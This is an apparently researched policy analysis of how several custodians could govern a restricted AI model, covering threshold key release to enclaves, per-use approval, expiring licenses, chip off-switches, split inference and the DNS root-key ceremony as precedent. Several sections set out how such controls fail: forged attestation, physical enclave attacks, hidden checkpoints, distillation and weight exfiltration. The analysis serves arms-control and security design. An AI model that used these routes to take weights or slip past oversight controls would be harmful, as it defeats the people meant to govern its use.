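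How the system counts the votes also matters. The custodians could sign their approvals and send them to one broker that holds the whole key and releases it after the third signature. That is easy to build, but whoever runs the broker can ignore the count. If each custodian instead votes by sending its own key share straight to the enclave, no official or server outside the enclave has enough shares to open the model. A treaty among rivals would almost certainly need the second arrangement, with each custodian running its own broker and checking the attestation itself.

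### What counts as one use

"Approval for every use" can mean approval for every model load, session, task or query. A model load begins when the enclave receives the key and ends when it erases the weights, and may last for months. A session is a limited period of work by named people. A task is one job with a stated goal, such as checking the grid software for flaws. A query is one input to the model and its output, and an AI agent may make thousands of queries in one task.

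The choice largely determines whether people can do the reviewing. Suppose operators send a million queries an hour and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each. Each hour's queries would take about 167,000 hours to review. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so one custodian would need about 700,000 reviewers. If three custodians reviewed every query separately, they would need 2.1 million in total.

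A million queries an hour is plausible. *Beyond Training* lists the rate limits AI companies set for customers, and Anthropic's top standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute, or 240,000 an hour. Five such customers could together exceed a million. A restricted model might have far fewer users, but even a thousand queries an hour would require about 700 reviewers.

A government office could handle approvals under the other meanings. The demand and review times in this table are invented, except for the query figures just given.

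| Use | Demand | Review time for each | Full-time reviewers per custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model load | 2 a week | 40 hours | 2 |
| Session | 20 a day | 1 hour | about 4 |
| Task | 500 a day | 1 hour | about 88 |
| Query | 1 million an hour | 10 minutes | about 700,000 |

Approval for every query therefore has to come from an automated rule. People write and sign the rule, and software applies it to each query. People can still review doubtful cases, but if the rule referred one query in a thousand to them, each custodian would again need about 700 reviewers at the higher volume.

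Approving smaller units, such as tasks or queries, also changes how approval is enforced. Decrypting the weights takes about half an hour, which is too slow to repeat for each query. Instead, the model would stay loaded, and the program in the enclave would refuse any query without a valid approval. Encryption prevents unapproved loads, but once the model is in memory, only the program can block unapproved queries. A custodian that approves tasks or queries therefore has to trust more code than one that approves only loads.

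The custodians could run the rule on their own servers or inside the enclave. If they use their own servers, they can change the rule immediately, but every query has to travel to those servers and back. If a round trip takes 0.3 seconds, an agent that makes 1,000 queries one after another is delayed by five minutes, which most users would probably accept. Running the rule inside the enclave adds almost no delay, and the custodians control it by deciding which version to approve.

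Companies already use such rules. *Beyond Training* reports that all four providers it examined can automatically filter a model's outputs and restrict the actions of AI agents. It rates filters as inadequate against a skilled adversary who can train the model further, since training can remove some of the safeguards. Custody should help here, because an operator without readable weights can't retrain the model elsewhere, and a retrained version would have a hash that the custodians had not approved. That protection lasts only as long as the enclave keeps the operator out, and *Beyond Training* finds none of the twenty mechanisms it surveys adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

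Reviewing queries one at a time can also hide their overall purpose. An operator could divide an attack on a foreign power grid into hundreds of ordinary programming questions. Custodians have a better chance of noticing this when they review whole tasks, so a reasonable scheme might have people approve each task and software check that the queries stay within it.

Automation complicates the silence test too. If the custodians' officials all stop acting, the operator can still run the model, but only as long as the custodians' servers keep approving queries. Custodians who want their own silence to stop the model should make the automatic approval rule expire unless they sign it again.

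### Keeping part of the model elsewhere

Key release puts the whole model on the operator's premises and relies on the enclave to protect it. The parties could instead split inference (running the trained model) between the operator and a monitored site, so that neither holds all the weights.

A language model consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and passes a new list to the next. In a model with 100 layers, the operator might keep the first and last ten, and the monitored site the 80 in between. The operator turns its prompt into numbers, runs the first ten layers and sends the result to the site. The site runs its 80 layers and sends the result back, and the operator runs the last ten. If the site stops responding, the operator has only 20 of the 100 layers and can't run the model. An enclave on the operator's premises is no longer essential,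 because breaking into the operator's machines reveals only the 20 layers the operator already has.

The arrangement is expensive for the custodians because their site has to hold most of the weights and enough chips to do about 80 percent of the calculation, rather than just a 32-byte key. It also slows the model down. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each new token has to pass through all the layers. At one round trip of 0.05 seconds per token, a 1,000-token answer takes about 50 seconds longer.

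Splitting the model also doesn't keep the prompt secret. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025), on software that splits a model among several ordinary computers, warns that the numbers passed between them may expose sensitive information about the prompt. From the same traffic, the operator can see the inputs and outputs of the layers it lacks, and with enough examples it might train replacements. That should be harder when more layers are missing, which is a reason to give the monitored site most of the model.

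In the most extreme version of this approach, the monitored site keeps everything and the operator only sends queries. Scher and Thiergart call it promising to keep weights inside a data center with strong security and monitor that data center closely. The custodians could then refuse a query directly, without having to release or erase a key. But whoever ran the site would have the physical control that the operator had before, so the parties would have to trust them.

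### How far a rating for training runs carries over

Ansari rates joint approval of training runs as "speculative" and compares it to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. That rating does not automatically apply to running a finished model. Ansari's *Beyond Training* covers that subject in twenty mechanisms, none of which is approval by several parties.

Per-use approval should be easier to enforce for finished models than for training runs, because custodians can withhold the key to a restricted model. A training run starts with chips and data, so there is no encrypted file to withhold, and the chips themselves have to block unapproved work. *Beyond Training* rates running a model inside an attested enclave as near-term, meaning roughly two to three years, and attributes the delay to companies' product decisions rather than missing technology. As of May 2026, none of the four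 providers offered this through the interface customers use to query its models, although Google and Amazon both sold enclaves as cloud services.

Some of Ansari's open questions carry over. The parties still have to choose the signatories, decide how to manage their keys and decide what happens when a signatory fails to answer. Delay matters little for a model load that lasts for weeks, but more for tasks and queries. The opponent is still a state with its own engineers and physical possession of the chips.

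For model loads, "speculative" is probably too pessimistic a description of the engineering. Secret sharing is decades old, and OPAQUE reports that it has released a key to attested hardware. Five research institutes could probably test a 3-of-5 release with a small open model on a single H100. The trial would show how votes, timeouts and renewals work in practice, but it would provide little evidence of whether the enclave could withstand an attack by its owner.

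## Licenses that last for a set time or amount of computing

Custodians can also license an operator to run the model for a set time or amount of computing. The operator then doesn't need to contact anyone until the license ends. The state in the earlier example might get a 30-day license to run its vulnerability-finding model. A license for a single task is the same as per-use authorization, and one that never expired would give the custodians no control over daily use.

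Most of the detailed designs license AI chips rather than models. They are still useful here because they explain how a machine can enforce a limit that its owner wants to break.

### Offline licensing in firmware

Under offline licensing, a chip works only with a signed license, which it can check without a network connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that manufacturers could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software. It was meant to make smuggled or stolen chips useless.

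A regulator signs each license, a small file that identifies one chip, includes a serial number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a current data-center chip, that is just under a week of continuous running.

The chip checks the regulator's signature. It also checks that the license names this chip, so that an owner can't use one license on thousands of chips. It then checks that the license's serial number is higher than any it has used before, so that nobody can use a license twice. If the license passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license.

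Recording the serial number requires memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests using tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 fuses and each license used up one, each license would have to last at least 18 days for the fuses to last five years. An owner could also save up licenses and keep using the chip after the regulator had stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could issue new licenses only after receiving attested evidence that the chip had used its old ones.

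Licenses enforced by firmware could be introduced quickly. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that existing chips could have the system within a year. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out a commercial precedent in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which is that Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra functions on its processors. But Intel's customers are not states with their own chip laboratories, so the precedent doesn't show that such licenses would withstand an attack by one.

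A determined owner would attack the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common method, which is to load altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage exactly when it checks the manufacturer's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly pass, and the altered firmware can then leave out the licensing system.

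### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design for embedded off-switches tries to remove that single point of failure by scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block does a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops doing it when its license runs out.

A block starts with a usage allowance of zero and generates a random 128-bit challenge. The chip's owner passes it to the authorizer, who signs a license valid only for that challenge. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls. Because each license is tied to a new random challenge, the block doesn't need a permanent record of old licenses.

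An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits next to them. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, and take up less than 1 percent of the chip's area.

The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and the chip then needs a new license before it can do anything. For an operator in a war zone, a power cut might therefore be a bigger problem than a cut network cable.

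So far this is only a design. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding comparable hardware to all the leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. The custodians of a single model could skip the second wait because they would need only enough new chips to run that model, provided the model couldn't run on any others.

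### What it would take to license a model

Chip licenses fall short of that condition. They limit how much a chip computes, not what it computes, so a licensed chip can run a weather forecast or a forbidden cyberattack. An operator with readable weights could also use older chips, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts will remain in service for a long transition period. Petrie leaves licenses for specific weights to future work.

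To license a model, the parties would first have to encrypt its weights as described earlier, so that only licensed machines can decrypt them and no readable copy survives elsewhere. The license would also have to name the model, and a component in the machine would have to check that the loaded model matches. An enclave can do this by hashing the weights as it loads them, but a security block that routes data can't identify which model the data belongs to. When the license ended, the enclave would erase everything, as it does after a single approved job.

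In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose a license that specifies the identity of the model, a computing budget, a time window and a policy. They designed it for AI agents whose operation a community would approve or reject at regular intervals. People make that decision slowly, while the chip checks every use against the license locally, without contacting them. The budget must be in a unit that hardware can count, such as arithmetic operations, running time or tokens. In a treaty, the policy could list the tasks the custodians had agreed to.

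A license should probably limit both time and the amount of computing. If custodians limit only the time, an operator with ten times as many chips can do ten times as much work before the deadline. With only a computing limit, the operator can leave the model idle and save its allowance to use when the custodians object. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk for chips that count cycles instead of using a clock, and suggest usage reports to address it.

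The budget also has to cover the whole system, so the 25 or more H100s that hold a two-terabyte model would have to share one count. The license would have to be tied to one launch of the enclave, as key release already is, or the operator could start two copies of the model and use the same budget twice.

A model license built this way is the key-release procedure with an end date, much like the renewals in the Weight Custody Manifest. Its security would depend on one enclave and its clock rather than on thousands of separate blocks. The parties could use chips that have both the enclave and the blocks, but Petrie's security target is less reassuring for a single model than for a country's whole stock of chips. The blocks are meant to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a non-state group with about a billion dollars. A state would need to unlock only a few dozen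 chips to run one restricted model, and it could spend a great deal on each. Aarne and Petrie warn that compromising a single device might be enough to take the weights.

### Why expiry is more reliable than a stop signal

Custodians could instead let the model run indefinitely and send a signed order to stop if something went wrong. This would involve much less paperwork, but the operator could block the order by unplugging a cable. In a footnote on chip licenses, Petrie and colleagues conclude that expiry is the only reliable way to turn off a chip remotely, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip.

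The operator controls the cable and can block messages from the custodians, but if licenses expire, this also blocks the next license, and the model stops when the current one runs out. The custodians don't need to know where the chips are.

A drawback of expiring licenses is that accidents can also stop the model. If a storm cuts the connection, a system that runs until it receives a stop signal keeps running, but one that depends on licenses eventually shuts down, even though nobody objects to its use. Custodians also can't take back a license they have already issued. If they expect the operator to obey, they could still send a stop signal for an immediate shutdown, and rely on the license expiring if the signal didn't work.

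An expired license can slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. Ansari describes a RAND version of offline licensing in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. At that speed, the chip is close to useless for general computing. The limit may be too weak for a restricted model, though, because a search for software flaws that normally took an hour would still finish in about four days.

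However, halting whole chips disrupts other work on the same system, as *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out. If the license covers a model, the enclave can erase that model's key and leave the chips free for other work.

### Rules that expire after three months

If several governments are custodians, a license can also expire because they can't agree on its terms. Aarne and Petrie consider this problem for the rules that the sealed AI chips described earlier would enforce. In the configuration they set out, the approvers would be major states or groups of states, and all of them must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and a chip without a current set locks down.

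Requiring unanimous approval gives every approver a veto, which is more dangerous when licenses expire. A government that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules when the approvers can't all agree on new ones.

If that group is too small, it can cheat. For example, a government that can extend rules alone could sign stricter rules with the others, then secretly renew the old ones for its own data center. The chips there can't detect that stricter rules exist. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but if there are only three approvers, any two can block an extension and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips attest to which rules they are using, although a government could claim that the chips in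 its secret data center had been lost in transit. They leave another idea to further research: each government's signing device could number everything it signs, so that it can't approve two conflicting sets of rules.

These proposals concern what chips may compute, but the same division could work for a restricted model. All five custodians might have to agree before the state could use the model for a new purpose, while any three could renew permission for an existing one. A single government could then prevent the state from using the model against foreign networks but couldn't stop it from continuing to check its own power grid. Splitting the key wouldn't be enough to enforce this, since any three shares unlock the model for any purpose. The program in the enclave would also have to count signatures and require all five for a new purpose.

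Petrie and colleagues also suggest a baseline of computing that is always allowed. A chip whose rules or license had expired would fall back to this baseline instead of shutting down. The baseline might permit any computation on a small enough cluster of chips, or specific work that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. It is meant to limit the authorities' power over the chips' owners, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights.

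A baseline for a restricted model could guarantee that the state can keep using it for a narrow purpose, such as checking a fixed list of the state's own grid software, even if every custodian refused to renew the license. The custodians would then have no control over that use, so they couldn't force the operator to install a fix if the baseline had a flaw. Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release. An allowance for small clusters would be a mistake here, because a cluster of 25 chips, which is small by the standards of AI data centers, might be enough to run the whole model.

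### How long a license should last

The license length that custodians choose determines several things at once. The table applies to an operator that runs the model all year, renews each license just as the old one ends, and never loses power to its machines.

| License length | Requests per year | Longest unapproved use after a refusal | Longest communications failure the operator can survive |
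|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 365 | 1 day | 1 day |
| 90 days | about 4 | 90 days | 90 days |

The last two columns are identical because the machine can't distinguish a refusal to renew its license from a broken cable. If it receives a one-day license at noon on Monday and nothing afterwards, it will run until noon on Tuesday, whatever the reason for the silence. This protects the operator for a day if the cable breaks just after noon on Monday, but it also allows a day of unapproved use if the custodians change their minds then. A one-hour license would limit the unapproved use to an hour, but it would also limit the operator's protection to an hour.

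Both figures are maximums. If the cable breaks a minute before a license ends, the operator has only a minute left. It can avoid this by renewing early. If it renews a 90-day license every 30 days, it always has at least 60 days left and makes about 12 requests a year. An operator refused at one of those renewals also has 60 days left, so early renewal doesn't make the two figures differ either. The new license must replace what is left of the old one. In Petrie's 2025 design, each license adds to the allowance instead, so an operator that received 90 days' worth every 30 days would gain 60 surplus days each time.

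Short licenses also take more work. If each review took an hour, hourly renewal would require round-the-clock reviewing, or about four full-time reviewers per custodian. Custodians would probably automate the renewals, and then a renewed license would mean only that nobody had intervened. Very long licenses delay the effect of both refusals to renew and changes to the rules. Petrie and Aarne point out that a chip with a three-month license can run for three months without complying with new rules.

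Petrie recommends that chip licenses last for days, to allow time to restore communication another way, such as by satellite link or by a courier with a storage device. The same reasoning suggests a minimum length for model licenses. If a courier needs two days to take the machine's challenge to the custodians and two more to bring back the license, a one-day license will expire on the way. A one-week license would leave some margin.

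Petrie and Aarne propose making frequent renewals easier with data diodes, devices that let data into a building but not out. That works if the machine only has to receive a license, as in the 2024 firmware design, but not if it issues a random challenge, which has to leave the building before anyone can answer it. Petrie's 2025 paper includes a variant in which each block combines its identity number with a count of the licenses it has used. The custodians could presumably predict the combined number and send the license without being asked. They would also learn less about when the operator is busy if renewals followed a fixed schedule.

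The operator can make long failures rarer without asking for a longer license. If three of five custodians must approve a renewal, a failure prevents renewal only if it cuts off at least three of them. Separate cables and satellite links to each custodian would make that less likely. This helps with accidents, but not with an enemy that can cut every route at once.

A limit on total use reduces the harm that an operator can do before a long license expires. Suppose a license lasts 90 days but allows only 90 hours of running time. After a refusal, the operator could misuse the model for at most 90 hours, or less than four days of continuous use, compared with 2,160 hours without the limit. The same 90 hours would be available during a communications failure, and they would last the full 90 days if the operator needed the model for only an hour a day.

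## What each kind of custodian can prevent

A 30-day license gives custodians less control than approving every task, but more than holding a backup. For example, the state with the vulnerability-finding model has five custodians, any three of whom can act together. Per-use custodians approve each task, while the license covers a month of use at a time.

The table compares the arrangements across six events. Its entries are inferences from the designs described so far, and the last two columns assume that the enclave works as intended.

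| Event | Recovery-only custody | Per-use authorization | 30-day license |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator attempts a forbidden use | Custodians can do nothing | Custodians can refuse if they recognize the purpose | Custodians can do nothing until the license ends, unless the enclave's program blocks the use |
| A thief takes the encrypted file | The thief still needs the working key or three shares | The thief still needs three shares | Same as per-use |
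| A thief takes a readable copy | Custodians can do nothing | The enclave makes the theft harder, but nobody can undo it | Same as per-use |
| The operator loses its key | Custodians restore access | The operator has no such key to lose | Same as per-use |
| Custodians decide to stop a running model | They have no means to | It stops when the current task ends | It stops within 30 days |
| Three custodians collude | They can open the model if recovery is independent | They can open it, approve any use or block every use | Same as per-use, but approvals and refusals can take up to 30 days to wear off or take effect |

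### How the six events play out

Suppose officials want to use the model against a foreign power grid. Under recovery-only custody, they can load it with their own key without notifying the custodians. Under per-use authorization, they have to send a request, and the custodians would refuse an honest one. The officials can lie about the purpose, but a named official has to sign the request and the custodians keep a copy. Under a license, the officials already have permission to run the model, so only a rule in the enclave's program can stop them before the license expires at the end of the month.

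All three arrangements encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, as RAND recommends to protect against model theft. They differ in where a thief could get the key. Under recovery-only custody, the same organization holds both the encrypted weights and the working key, so one well-placed insider might take both. Under the other two, an insider could copy the encrypted weights but would then need three foreign custodians' shares or a way into the running enclave.

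A readable copy is much worse, because custodians can't disable it. One possible safeguard is a lock inside the model. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) remove a small set of influential weights and use them as the key. Without those weights, accuracy on an image test with 100 categories fell to 1.02 percent, about the same as guessing. Earlier locks, which further training can undo, left accuracy as high as 87 percent. The method would help if a thief found a copy without the key. But a running model needs all its weights in memory, so an operator that broke into the enclave could take the complete set. Wang and colleagues exclude such attacks from their scope.

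Recovery-only custody exists to protect against losing the key. Per-use authorization moves this risk to the custodians. If three of the five lose their shares, the remaining two cannot load the model again, so per-use custodians need to test their shares as carefully as recovery-only custodians do. A license gives them some time to repair the damage, because the running enclave still has the data key. The enclave can wrap that key for a new set of custodians before the license ends if its approved program includes that function.

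Recovery-only custodians cannot stop a running model by destroying their key shares, because that only removes the backup. Per-use custodians can stop it by refusing to authorize the next task. But if they approve whole model loads instead of individual tasks, and a load lasts for months, letting a 30-day license expire would stop the model sooner. So how long each approval lasts matters more here than whether the treaty calls it a license.

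If three custodians collude and get a copy of the encrypted file, they can open the model under per-use authorization, just as they can in independent recovery. The state can prevent this by keeping part of the key, as in assisted recovery, but it would then need a backup of that part.

Per-use custodians can also collude to shut the state out of its own model, since if any three refuse, only two are left to approve. They could instead collude with the state, with three friendly governments approving the attack on the foreign grid. If that approval were a license, the other custodians might have to wait a month for it to expire.

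### What a backup preserves

Recovery-only custodians have no control over ordinary use, but they may be useful after an incident. Suppose someone attacks a foreign power grid through an unknown software flaw, and investigators suspect the state's model was involved. The state replies that it has retired that version and deleted the weights. Custodians with an independent backup could restore the model inside an enclave and test it on the software the attacker exploited.

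If the model found the same flaw within an hour, investigators would know that it could have helped, but not whether it did, because the weights contain no record of what anyone asked. With assisted recovery, the state could prevent the inspection by withholding its part of the key.

A backup can also undo the damage if retraining makes a model worse or an intruder alters the weights. The operator can compare the hash of the model in use with that of the deposited version, and restore the deposited version if they differ unexpectedly.

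### Permission to run and control over questions

Key-release systems usually control whether a model can run, but not what people ask it to do. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected programs across many servers, releases a key based on the measured state of the machine, the identity of the program and a rule about which programs may have which key. Its examples of what a key might protect include model weights, datasets and proprietary code. The same conditions work for all of them because they don't depend on what the program will do with the data.

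Once the enclave has the key, the custodians depend on the program inside it. Besides rejecting files they haven't approved, the program could deny the model a network connection. The model could then write a report about a flaw but couldn't break into other computers itself.

Nobody controls what happens to the report after it leaves the enclave, and other countries' grids may have the same flaw. The custodians might let the program release only repaired code, without a description of the flaw. That would slow an attacker, but an expert can often find a flaw by comparing the repaired code with the original. If a model's answers are themselves dangerous, custodians have to decide before it runs whether they accept every use of the answer.

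### What per-use control takes for granted

A custodian's refusal works only if the operator has no other way to run the model or a good substitute for it. This requires four things: no readable copy has survived from training, the approved software can't export the weights, the enclave's owner can't see inside it, and the rules cover models derived from the restricted one.

Copies from training are hard to rule out because custodians can't check that no copy exists anywhere. Training saves intermediate versions called checkpoints, and one from the last week might be nearly as good as the finished model. Gekker and colleagues note that efforts to use enclaves have focused on running models, although training pipelines handle equally sensitive material. If a state kept one checkpoint, it could send the custodians honest requests for its grid work, accept every refusal and do the forbidden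 work on the hidden copy. Custodians are in a better position if a foreign developer trained the model and delivered it already encrypted, because then the state never had a readable copy, though they would still have to trust the developer.

If the approved software can export the weights, they can leak even when the attestation is genuine, because the custodians will release the key to that software. Code review is the main defense, but limiting the bandwidth out of the enclave also helps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires systems with direct access to protected weights to be on isolated networks that run only authorized software and limit how fast data can leave. Transfers above that limit must use encrypted physical media.

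Limiting the speed of a model's outgoing connection could greatly slow the theft of its weights. At one gigabyte per second, two terabytes of weights would leave in about half an hour. A model that produces 1,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, needs only 4,000 bytes per second. At that speed, the weights would take roughly 16 years to leave, or four years if a thief could compress them to a quarter of their size. However, a state that wanted to take the weights could remove a limit it controlled, so the custodians would need to build the limit into the protected hardware or station inspectors beside it.

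Even if the original weights never leave the enclave, the state can fine-tune the model inside it to produce a substitute that escapes the rules. The substitute has new weights and a new hash, so the treaty has to state that the rules apply to derived models too. The enclave can enforce this by encrypting the new weights under the custodians' key before saving them.

Distillation is harder to stop. The state would train a second model to imitate the first, using answers it obtained through approved requests. At a hypothetical 500 tasks a day and 20,000 tokens per task, it would collect about 3.65 billion tokens in a year, which is a lot of material for teaching an existing model one skill. The second model would only have to match the original at finding vulnerabilities. Custodians could limit the number of requests, withhold the model's reasoning and watch for questions that look designed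 to collect training data. Gekker and colleagues suggest measures of this kind but consider distillation an open problem for many uses.

### Enclaves in their owner's hands

The assumption that the enclave is secure is the most exposed of these, because the state has the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a combined enclave that covers more hardware than the single-chip enclaves Ansari described in April 2026. It includes the main processor, several graphics processors and the connections between them. It is designed to protect weights as they move among the chips, which is necessary for a model too large for one chip.

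Extending the enclave to more chips doesn't make it resist more kinds of attacker. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers who can only send queries, those who control the surrounding software, those who hold the device, and those who can take chips apart in a laboratory. They say that enclaves protect against hostile software but only some attacks by someone who holds the device, and that resisting laboratory attacks requires a separately justified physical barrier. They write about small devices in the field, but a state that hosts a restricted model has all four kinds of access to a data-center chip.

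*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical physical attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extracted secrets from enclaves. The TEE.fail researchers also ran work outside Nvidia's protected mode while still passing Nvidia's attestation. Intel (2025) replied that such physical attacks remained out of scope for its protections. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) reports a physical attack that interferes with protected machines on both Intel and AMD platforms and can also forge attestation on Intel's TDX.

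Some attacks don't require physical access. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the company hosting an AMD enclave could read protected data and, with one of the two attacks, forge attestation. If a manufacturer can fix such a flaw with an update, custodians can refuse to release keys to machines that haven't installed it. They have no such remedy for the 2025 physical attacks because, according to *TEE Anchor*, fixing those requires changes to the hardware.

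These attacks could defeat per-use authorization in two ways. If the state can read an enclave's memory, it can wait for an approved task and copy the weights. If it can forge attestation, it can trick the custodians into sending their shares to an ordinary computer that it controls. Either attack would need to succeed only once, because the state would then have the data key or the weights and wouldn't need another approval. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, points to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

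*TEE Anchor* observes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are safer from physical attacks. This helps a company that rents servers from a cloud provider it trusts, but it doesn't protect custodians from a state that runs the data center, because the guards work for the state. Custodians would benefit only if they controlled some of the guards, seals or cameras. Otherwise, they should assume that a hostile state might break into a commercial enclave in its own data center, especially if the model is valuable enough to justify a long effort.

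### A module built to hold weights

In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues propose a new device, the secure weight module, as one way to protect weights from the most capable states. It would store and run a model entirely inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The module would accept inputs and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights.

Gekker and colleagues mainly argue that enclaves have too many parts, since even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. A module could do without the operating system, the drivers and the chip's general-purpose instructions. It would hold the weights in one part of its memory and inputs and results in another, with only fixed pathways between them. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that certain leaks can't happen in a device this simple,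 which is probably impractical for a commodity processor with billions of transistors. Gekker and colleagues suggest that such modules could support international agreements on how states use models.

The module doesn't exist yet. Banks and cloud companies already use hardware security modules for fairly simple cryptography, but a weight module would need the equivalent of a full graphics processor inside the enclosure. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years. They expect the complete module to be several years from production. They also say that someone must decide early who generates and holds its keys, which the chip manufacturer does by default in today's enclaves. In a treaty among rivals, that manufacturer would probably be based in one of their countries.

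A finished module could protect the weights better, but the custodians would still have to judge the purpose of each request, and distillation would still be possible. The module might also make a backup more important. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker can set off a device's tamper alarm to shut it down. If a weight module erased its contents whenever it detected tampering, an intruder or an accident could destroy the working copy, and the operator would need recovery custodians to restore it.

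Another approach builds the model into the chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes chips from the company Taalas whose transistors encode the weights, so each chip can run only one model. Copying the model would require reverse-engineering the chip. But the chip has no encrypted file to unlock, so custodians who wanted to approve each use would have to control the chip through a license or an off-switch. The state also couldn't update the model without making new chips.

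### Whether detection is enough

Supporters of per-use authorization could reply that it doesn't have to be unbreakable. If a state expects others to notice a violation and respond, it may obey the rules even though it could break them.

Requests for per-use authorization leave evidence that recovery-only custody lacks. In *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, each approved operation produces a receipt, and inspectors could compare these receipts with the enclave's count of its runs. Refusals can leave a record too. In the test that the Agentic AI Foundation described, the key broker gave a reason for its refusal. If custodians refused a request to examine a particular foreign program and someone attacked that program a month later, investigators could start with whoever made the request.

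Missing requests are harder to interpret. Suppose the custodians think there is a 5 percent chance that the state has a secret copy of the model. An honest state sends no requests in one month out of ten, because it has no work for the model. A state with a secret copy sends none in three months out of ten. After one silent month, the chance of a secret copy is

(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.015 / 0.11, or about 14 percent.

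That might justify an inspection but not sanctions. A careful state would also keep sending ordinary requests as cover, so the custodians would see no gap in requests.

Investigators who find a suspicious model can try to trace its origin. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for inferring which base model a modified version came from, and watermarks in the weights that still identify a copy after it has been modified. These methods are most useful when a stolen model circulates publicly. If a state runs its copy in a closed military data center, investigators have nothing to examine. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly argues that tracing a model's outputs makes misuse less anonymous but can't prevent it.

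Whether detection is enough also depends on how quickly the harm occurs. If a state uses the model for a year to stockpile software flaws, other governments may have time to find out and object. If it uses the model to shut down a power grid overnight, evidence from the custodians' records will help only with the response. A treaty that relies on detection therefore needs members who will act on imperfect evidence, and some confidence that the first violation won't be catastrophic.

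If detection is enough, the custodians may not need the power to refuse. The state could keep its own key, and the enclave could send the custodians a signed notice of every run. The state could block those notices by unplugging a cable, so the enclave would have to wait for a receipt before starting each run. The custodians' servers could issue receipts automatically, but this would be per-use authorization with a rule that approves everything, and the model would be unavailable whenever those servers were down.

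## The internet's root key, which has both kinds of custodian

The domain name system, the internet's directory, has had both kinds of custodian since 2010. It turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker who forged its answers could send a bank's customers to a fake site, so the system lets computers check signatures on the answers. Each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below, and the root key-signing key is at the top. It signs the keys that the company Verisign uses to sign the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org. The computers that check signatures, called resolvers, store the public half of the root key and start every check from it. A thief with the private half could make resolvers accept forged answers.

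IANA, part of the nonprofit ICANN, operates the root key and keeps it in hardware security modules at two guarded facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 outside custodians, with seven cryptographic officers for each facility and seven recovery key share holders. They come from countries including Iceland, Zimbabwe and China. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign may serve.

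### Officers for routine signing, share holders for disasters

The officers are needed whenever IANA uses the key. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires three of a facility's seven officers to activate the hardware with their smart cards. Each card is kept in a tamper-evident bag inside a deposit box in the facility's safe, and its officer holds the metal key to the box. At a signing ceremony, the officers watch every step but staff do the signing, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by a serving officer. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which is set in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) and is not secret. The protection comes from the safes, the cameras and the number of people involved.

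A ceremony needs at least seven trusted people: three officers, two staff to enter the safe room and two more to open the safes. IANA assumes that each has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest and puts the chance of finding a full group of conspirators below one in a million. On the same assumption, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4 percent, and the rest of the protection comes from also needing corrupt staff. If a hostile state were the operator, its staff would not provide that protection. The calculation also assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others', which is more plausible for volunteers from different organizations than for allied governments.

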